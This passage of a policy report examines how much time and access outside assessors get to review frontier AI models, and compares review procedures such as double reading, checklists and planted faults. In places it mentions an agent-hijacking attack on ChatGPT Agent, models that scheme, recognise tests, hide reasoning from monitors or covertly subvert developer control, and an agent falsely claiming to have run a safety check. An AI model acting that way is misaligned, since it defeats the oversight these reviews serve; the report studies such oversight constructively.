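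A case from 2025 shows how extra time can change a reviewer's conclusion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used that access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, the team got around those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). If CAISI had been required to report after its first analysis, it would have called the flaws harmless. The case shows that outside reviewers find real faults, but it doesn't show that they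 find them before release, because the product was already on sale.

METR complained of limited time to test o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, when other testers were telling the Financial Times about similarly short deadlines. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models* quotes METR's view that the models would probably have scored higher if testers had put more effort into drawing out their abilities. METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

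The table lists these cases with later ones, including entries from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo is a British-founded organisation that tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The entries for 2024 and 2025 are historical, and a dash means that FedScoop or Apollo gives no detail.

| Assessor and subject | Time | Version tested | Stated limits |
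|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | – | Pre-release model | – |
| METR: o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Limited; no figure reported | For o3, early checkpoints and final candidates | More effort would probably have raised scores |
| Apollo: Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | A checkpoint | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| METR: Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Internal systems | Covered only some of the systems |
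| Apollo: GPT-5.5, April 2026 | – | A representative final checkpoint | – |

Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm than the comparison models. Without knowing how long Apollo had access to GPT-5.5, readers cannot tell whether this conclusion rests on two days of testing or two months.

Apollo's calendar also gives an idea of its workload, with nine entries for three developers between late September 2025 and early July 2026, an average of one every five weeks. Two entries are dated 5 February 2026, one for Apollo's findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and one for its refusal to assess Opus 4.6 formally. The list includes no reason for the refusal, and competing deadlines are only one possibility. Models have also become harder to assess because they recognise tests. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark did so more often than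 any model it had examined before.

Assessors can avoid the launch deadline by reporting after release. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model came out. Such a review can change the next decision or prompt a correction, but it adds no review capacity before the model ships.

Outside reviewers also save time by taking some things on trust. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on unpublished evidence, including an internal survey, and it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

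### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors" and study the company's work over weeks or months instead of testing a nearly finished model. Earlier audits usually took place between the end of training and the launch. *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, an article in Uruguay's El Observador, described that period as too short to detect misaligned behaviour or to monitor how a company uses a model internally.

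The most detailed terms concern Apollo. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert attempts to undermine their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
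- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

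Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. A further assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect release decisions, which is the closest either assessment comes to examining sign-off itself.

Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

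GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol came out the day after the announcement, so none of these assessments could have influenced their release. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo did not say when it would begin. Even if it began at once, its four months would last until mid-March 2027, and at its autumn pace OpenAI would release about three more versions in that time. The assessors therefore don't have to finish by a launch date, but OpenAI can also launch without waiting for their findings.

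### Contact with staff, and the right to publish

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

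Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. After the October dismissals, some employees may be unwilling to raise a concern on those terms. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots. They can also save an assessor time, since an employee who knows which test result worried the team can find it in an hour instead of a week.

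OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally. In its announcement, as quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promised access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints. A pre-release tester who can only send questions to a finished model sees none of these sensitive materials.

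OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo, or redact it from Apollo's two planned reports, on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's main protection in a dispute is therefore its ability to inform the public. Transluce has less of this protection because it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

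The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after a public commitment. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, argued that embedded auditing needs employee-level access and fails if a company hires auditors for one specific job. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but their main criticism matches the published terms.

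thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do. His objection was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic had gone further a month earlier, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

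METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. These terms followed difficult talks. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

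So far only METR has access at this level, the highest of three that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level, and in October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report from August. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has therefore largely kept its commitment with METR but has barely started with the other organisations.

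Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because employee-level access brings an employee's volume of reading, and just keeping up would take most of their time. Krell was commenting from outside, and METR does not have to read everything to find something important. But a clean report from six people is little evidence about the areas they had no time to examine.

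### Rules on review time

Few rules protect a reviewer's time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, giving at least 20 working days (four weeks) as an example of enough time for most evaluations of the gravest risks. At OpenAI's autumn release pace, a team that spent four weeks evaluating each model, one at a time, would have had about a week and a half left for other work before the next release.

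In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they run out.

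Thirty days is also a maximum. A reviewer who needs longer has no right to it, and the government can satisfy the order with a review that lasts one afternoon.

The government can still delay a release in practice. De Mooy cites GPT-5.6's two-week limited preview and an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The order was compulsory, and every customer who relied on those models lost them without warning. De Mooy thinks labs cooperate with the voluntary reviews because resisting would probably be worse for them.

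She wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government states its reasons and cites a law that allows it to keep the restriction. This would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely without explanation. It would also make release the default, just as approval is the default in patent law, so a model could be released unexamined if the reviewers ran out of time. The government has not disclosed how many people conduct the reviews.

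Under California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and state bodies can verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. This approach can reveal that a developer broke its own rules, but it sets no minimum time for a review, and a developer whose rules promise little can comply easily.

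| Arrangement | Binding? | Can it delay a release? | Who does the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but the law it helps companies comply with is | Yes, if the company allows the suggested time | The developer's evaluators or outside ones |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | By up to 30 days if the company cooperates | A government group led by the National Security Agency |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | It requires no approval before release | The developer, with checks by the state |
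| OpenAI's embedded assessments | By agreement with each assessor | No such power in the announced terms | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| METR's access at Anthropic | By agreement | No such power in the announced terms | Six METR employees |

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. The accord commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

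### The same few experts

Outside assessors take up some of the time of the people they are meant to help. Suppose six embedded assessors each have 30 usable hours a week, like the hypothetical in-house team in earlier examples. They would nominally double the team's capacity, from 180 hours to 360. But they need insiders to explain the systems, find records and check draft reports for secrets. If every four hours of outside work take one hour of an in-house reviewer's time, the in-house team loses 45 hours a week. With one release every eight weeks, the share of the team's time that is occupied rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. By the queueing formula, a half-day job that only insiders can do then waits 3.5 days instead of 0.8.

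Outside assessors save the developer time if they take over work its own staff would otherwise do. OpenAI's four assessments mostly cover additional questions, which makes the review better but not shorter. Better review may be the stronger argument for using outsiders, since METR's search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed could catch mistakes that in-house reviewers share.

It is also unclear whether there are enough qualified reviewers. If two developers and a regulator need help in the same month, they may all ask the same people. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access for evaluations. METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute, advises the European AI Office and belongs to a California cybersecurity task force. It is now embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also carried out the independent investigation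 of the Hugging Face attack, working through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The careers of people who contributed to the Carnegie report illustrate how small this field is. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Another of its writers works at Transluce. Each move either strengthens one reviewer's team and weakens another's, or takes a potential critic inside a developer. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors.

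Money could help, but it creates a conflict of interest. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. This protects its independence, but it also means that greater demand for its assessments brings in no fees to pay for more staff. Commercial firms such as Faculty can expand more easily, but they depend on customers who may prefer a favourable report.

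METR has tried to get more from its staff by assessing companies instead of individual models, an approach it set out in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which included unpublished details only with the companies' approval. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models are released.

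An assessment of this kind uses scarce experts better than eight rushed reviews of individual releases, and it covers models that never reach the public. But it can go out of date quickly if a company trains a much more capable model the month after METR finishes.

More assessors would not give any of them the power to delay a release. METR said in April 2025 that it had too little time with o3, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Publishing such complaints gives them some force, because a company that ignores a warning risks embarrassment if harm follows. But the assessors' report may come out months after the launch, and the company may have redacted the evidence that would persuade readers. A developer could easily give assessors more influence by agreeing not to release a model until they have finished, or at least until the company's leaders have answered their objections in writing.

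## Review procedures compared under load

A developer could protect a safety sign-off by waiting for outside assessors, having two people review the same evidence separately, fixing its thresholds in advance, using checklists, planting test items, limiting each reviewer's workload, or letting someone outside the product line stop a release. Hospitals, airports and aviation regulators have tried most of these, so there is some evidence of how well they work when people are busy. Much less is known about AI developers, which may use procedures they have never described in public.

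### Two reviewers, and a third to settle disagreements

A second reviewer can catch faults that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But two people with the same training, tools and background reading tend to overlook the same things. The correlation r measures this overlap. It is 0 when one reviewer's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer's miss rate is p, the share of faults that both miss is

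p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With r at 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 19.5% of faults (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21), more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were unrelated.

A third reviewer who settles disagreements will reduce false alarms, but can't recover a fault that both of the others missed, and may wrongly dismiss a real fault that only one of them reported. The last column of the table assumes that the third reviewer dismisses 30% of the real faults in dispute.

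| Correlation (r) | Both reviewers miss the fault | Missed after the third reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

In practice the third reviewer should do better than this, because a colleague has already pointed to the suspected fault.

Breast screening provides the best evidence. The European standard is two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, while a single reader is normal in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 screening examinations in which neither reader knew the other's result. The first readers found 616 cancers, or one for every 161 examinations. The second readers added 82, or 13% more, which works out to one extra cancer for about every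 1,200 examinations they read. With the second reader, the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* provides data for estimating the correlation between readers' misses. Eight radiologists found an average of 63.9% of cancers when reading alone and 68.6% when reading in pairs (28 in all) that discussed their disagreements. If their misses had been independent, the pairs would have found about 87%. The formula gives an r of about 0.8. The discussions did little harm, since they led pairs to dismiss only one cancer that the first reader had spotted, while double reading found 37 more.

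Radiologists with no shared bad habits could produce a correlation this high if 31% of the cancers were undetectable on the mammograms and each reader independently missed only 7% of the rest. A third or fourth reader would then add almost nothing. Similarly, if a model hides its reasoning from the monitors, more people reading the same transcripts won't find it, and reviewers need a different kind of test.

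The choice of second reader also matters. The two specialist breast radiologists among the eight found 25 of the 37 extra cancers. A developer might therefore gain more from a second reviewer with different expertise than from another member of the same team.

The hypothetical team of six has 1,440 hours between releases eight weeks apart. One full review takes 900 hours, so double review would take 1,800, or 125% of the team's time. Repeating the review for just the most important half would bring the total to 1,350 hours, leaving only 90 for unexpected work.

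The team could instead split the same hours between two people, but this may be worse. At the patent example's 10% chance per hour of finding a fault, one person working for 20 hours misses it 12% of the time. Two people working for 10 hours each also both miss it 12% of the time if their misses are independent, but 24% of the time if r is 0.5. The single reviewer is better only if more time keeps helping, which it won't for someone who doesn't recognise the fault as dangerous.

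A second reviewer who is short of time may simply look up what the first decided. British breast screening systems allow this, although readers who can't see each other's results recall more women and find more cancers. Settling disagreements also takes time. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues audited one British breast unit and counted 395 patients discussed at weekly meetings over 18 months, or about five a week (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, 2022). The meetings spared 183 of them a recall. A safety team could skip such meetings in a busy month without anyone outside noticing.

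It is unclear whether any AI developer has two people judge the same evidence before either sees the other's conclusion. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the report on a model's capabilities, but it starts from the findings of the team that wrote it. SecureBio and Sequitur Research came closer to double review when they both tested GPT-6.2's biological abilities. They got different results, and nothing public shows who resolved the difference, if anyone did.

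### Thresholds set in advance, with "hold" as the default

A threshold set before testing prevents people from lowering the standard once they know the result. But the developer also needs a rule for incomplete evidence, because a busy team will often reach the launch date before finishing its review.

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's transcripts is dangerous, and the developer plans to read 3,000 and release the model only if none of those is dangerous. Even if reviewers read all 3,000 and overlook nothing, there is a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) that the sample contains no dangerous transcript. If they can't finish in time, whether the model is released depends on the procedure's default.

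| Transcripts read by the launch date | Chance of release if the default is release | Chance of release if the default is hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,500 | 22% | 0% |
| 500 | 61% | 0% |

Reading fewer transcripts makes a dangerous model more likely to pass if the default is release, but only delays the launch if the default is hold. Real reviewers miss some dangerous transcripts, which weakens both rules. If they miss 30%, a dangerous model's chance of passing after 3,000 readings rises from 5% to 12%, and they would have to read about 4,300 transcripts to bring it back to 5%.

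A default hold also blocks some models that should be released. A model with a tenth as many dangerous transcripts would still fail this test 26% of the time. The developer could use a larger sample and allow one or two dangerous transcripts in it. This would distinguish the two models more reliably, but reviewers would have to read more transcripts.

The evidence from real decisions is indirect. Patent examiners who were short of time granted more patents, which is their default, but drug approvals bunched before deadlines even though the legal default is refusal. A written default therefore helps only if reviewers are willing to apply it when everyone expects approval.

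Repeated testing can also weaken a threshold without anyone formally changing it. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a test, and the team runs the test three times and accepts any pass, the chance rises to 49%. A team in a hurry may have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a bug in the software, so the rule should specify in advance how many attempts count and how to combine their results.

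OpenAI uses preset thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it uses no numerical threshold when it later judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic also sets capability thresholds, but it set no limit in advance for its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. If it had decided beforehand that three yes answers out of 16 meant a hold, the first count of five would have triggered one. Anthropic might still have lifted the hold after the follow-up interviews, but it would have had to explain why it set aside its own rule.

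### Checklists

A checklist helps people remember steps they already agree are necessary. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania (*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009). These percentages imply about 56 deaths before and 32 after. The study had no control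 group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed to the declines.

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result from Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. Deaths fell by only 8.5%, which was not statistically significant, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*. Results elsewhere are mixed. An Australian study found 23% fewer deaths, while an Italian one found 27% fewer within 90 days but no difference within 30 days.

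Patchy use may explain some of this variation. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a study by van Klei and colleagues in which staff fully completed a 22-item checklist for only 39% of 11,151 patients. The median number of items completed was 16. Deaths still fell after the hospital introduced the checklist, so partial use may be better than none. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common obstacle was resistance from individual members of the operating team, particularly senior doctors.

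A mandate can make the problem worse by giving managers completed forms to count. The quickest way to complete a form is for one person to tick every box, perhaps before the rest of the team arrives or after the operation has begun. The record looks the same whether or not anyone checked, and the busiest people have the most reason to take this shortcut. If the surgeon in charge treats the questions as a nuisance, a nurse is unlikely to insist on an answer.

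A checklist can still help when work is urgent. Weiser and colleagues found that in urgent operations, complications fell by 36% and deaths by 62% when teams used one. Going through the questions together may help teams most when they are in a hurry, because they are most likely to forget something then.

A safety review could discourage automatic ticking by asking for facts instead of a yes or no. Two such questions would address problems OpenAI has already had:

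- Which checkpoint did each test use, and which one is the company about to release?
- Which tester has the most serious doubts about the model, and what are they?

A checklist can make sure that someone raises an objection, but not that anyone acts on it. OpenAI, for example, released the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite objections. A checklist also can't list faults that nobody has thought of.

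OpenAI specifies what a Safeguards Report must contain, and these requirements serve partly as a checklist. OpenAI has not made public whether its Safety Advisory Group goes through a fixed set of questions together before making a recommendation.

### Planted faults

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version with a library of nearly 2,400 images of guns, knives, bombs and similar items. If a screener missed one, the software stopped the conveyor belt, reported the miss and instructed the screener to search the bag. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to collect the results every three months.

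Planted images counter the prevalence effect by making targets less rare, and screeners learn at once whether they were right. They also measure the miss rate during real work, which none of the other five procedures does. It is harder to show that they help screeners find real weapons, because so few real weapons turn up.

Planted images can reveal the effects of a heavy workload but don't prevent them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, described a study of planted-image data from airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. Airports can use such records to see when screeners need relief.

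Measuring one person's miss rate takes many planted items. If a reader misses 3 out of 10, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If they miss 30 out of 100, the range narrows to 21–40%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough. It also recommends using a large library of threat images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find, and allowing for factors that make some images harder, such as an awkward viewing angle or a crowded bag.

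The simplest planted fault in a model evaluation is a transcript in which an AI agent claims to have run a safety check but the log shows that it didn't. To test the people who inspect evaluation software, a colleague could change a copy of the grading code so that it counts some harmful answers as refusals. For readers of the final report, the fault could be a table that combines results from two checkpoints without a note saying so.

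Someone outside the review team would keep a sealed list of the planted faults and remove those faults before anyone calculated results or decided on the release. Otherwise a fake dangerous transcript could end up in the system card, or a planted error in the grading code could hide a real error. Readers would have to report every fault, even if they suspected it was a test.

Adding 100 planted transcripts to 10,000 real ones increases the reading by only 1%. If readers find six real dangerous transcripts and miss 30 of the 100 planted ones, the best estimate of the total number of real dangerous transcripts is about nine (6 ÷ 0.7), with a range of roughly eight to ten because the miss rate is uncertain. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. If staff make the planted ones hastily or reuse last year's, readers will learn to recognise them and the estimate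 will be too low.

OpenAI has tested its automated monitors in a similar way, using recorded and simulated incidents. No AI developer is known to have planted faults among the transcripts that its human reviewers read before a release.

### Limits on each reviewer's work

Limiting working time protects against fatigue and lapses of attention. The European Union limits airport screeners to 20-minute sessions, though many airports would find longer ones more practical. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the limit is a precaution, because researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. It is therefore a poor guide to how long someone should read transcripts.

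The hospital trials are better evidence, but they suggest that shorter hours can backfire if each person then has more to do. A developer that shortened its reviewers' hours would also need to limit how much each reviewer has to cover.

Suppose the invented team of six has to read 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each, or 833 hours in total. If each person reads for 30 hours a week, the team needs 4.6 weeks. If the developer limits reading to 20 hours a week because close reading is tiring, it needs 6.9 weeks. With that limit and a launch two weeks away, the team can read only 2,880 transcripts, or 29% of them. Without a limit, reviewers might get through far more by spending less time on each, and the final report would describe them all as reviewed. The limit at least makes the shortfall visible, so someone has to decide whether 29% is enough.

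Managers are most likely to suspend a workload limit just before a launch, when reviewers most need it. Staff may also work beyond it unofficially because they don't want to delay colleagues. A developer could reduce both risks by publishing reviewers' hours and the share of the material they read, alongside the results in the system card.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks limits how much work an individual reviewer can be given, and no other frontier developer is known to set such a limit. The EU's Code of Practice suggests allowing 20 working days for an evaluation, but a developer could still assign one person to three evaluations in the same month.

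### Stopping a release: the Boeing 737 MAX

The other procedures produce better evidence or clearer rules, but someone still has to be able to stop a release. If that person works for the executives who set the launch date, stopping the release may harm that person's career. Giving the power to someone outside the product line is meant to prevent this. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that such an arrangement can fail even when the outside body has full legal authority.

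The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, and its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed design errors and secrecy at Boeing as well as inadequate supervision by the FAA.

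The FAA was outside Boeing and could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had few people to check Boeing's work. Its Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, or about 33 for each FAA employee. An international panel of regulators found that only six of the 24 engineers were senior and that some of the others were new to this kind of work.

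The FAA also handed over more of the work as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The panel found that the delegated work included safety documents related to MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for its own review.

Another change to save FAA experts' time made it harder for them to learn about problems. Under an older system, company engineers who acted for the FAA dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The newer system put Boeing managers and advisers between them, partly to reduce inquiries to FAA specialists. In 2013, one of Boeing's representatives approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system instead of a new function. The committee concluded that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably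 have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls.

Boeing paid and supervised the representatives, which put them in a difficult position. More than 520 of them answered an internal survey in November 2016, during the certification of the MAX. Of these, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the conflict between their two roles. About two-thirds of the representatives did not answer, so the shares among all representatives could be higher or lower. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but people who fear the consequences may not report it even if they know how.

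The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). The experts had raised objections about the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents said they did not report concerns because they believed nobody would address them, although only a quarter of the staff responded.

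Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory, had no power to stop production. In June 2018, he emailed the head of the 737 programme that fatigue and schedule pressure were leading workers to bypass established procedures, and he recommended a temporary shutdown. He waited more than five weeks for a meeting, and the production rate continued to rise. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash, so his case shows how Boeing treated a warning but doesn't show that a shutdown would have saved lives.

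Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. Delegation is not always dangerous: the FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. A single disaster can't show how many faults delegated reviewers catch, but the record shows in detail how an overstretched regulator came to depend on the company it was supposed to check. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

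OpenAI's arrangements have some of the same weaknesses, since its leaders choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject their advice. The full board can reverse a decision, which is the closest the company comes to an outside power to stop a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive.

A developer that wanted to give someone real power to stop a release would have to protect that person's job and let testers contact them without going through a product manager. It would also have to provide enough staff to check the most important evidence independently. Without that staff, the person will have to accept more of the developer's own conclusions as releases speed up.

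### The six procedures side by side

The procedures take different amounts of time. For the invented team, a full second review would add 900 hours per release, while planted transcripts would add about 1% to the reading. Thresholds and the power to stop a release take little time until someone uses them, but then they can delay the release by weeks. In the last column, "not known" means that no public evidence shows that a developer uses the procedure.

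| Procedure | Error it reduces | Best evidence | How it weakens under load | Known use at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers and a third | One person's misses | Breast screening: second readers found 13% more cancers, but many misses overlapped | The second reviewer copies the first, or the team skips the second review | Separate outside tests and internal criticism; blind double review not known |
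| Preset thresholds and a default hold | Lowering the standard after seeing results | Indirect, from patent and drug decisions | Repeated tests, exceptions and a switch to unstructured judgement | OpenAI and Anthropic set capability thresholds; a general default hold not known |
| Checklists | Forgotten steps | Mixed: large gains in eight hospitals, no clear gain in Ontario | One person ticks the boxes without checking | OpenAI specifies the contents of reports; a shared checklist not known |
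| Planted test items | Misses of rare faults, and ignorance of the miss rate | Airport screening, mainly as a way to measure detection | Staff reuse old items that readers recognise | OpenAI tests automated monitors this way; use with human reviewers not known |
| Limits on work per reviewer | Lapses and fatigue | Hospital trials, provided that staffing rises too | Managers suspend the limit, or give people more to do per hour | Not known |
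| Stopping power outside the product line | Managers overruling a valid warning | One detailed failure, the 737 MAX | The overseer delegates more and relies on the developer's account | OpenAI's board can reverse decisions; a separate officer with sole power to stop a release not known |
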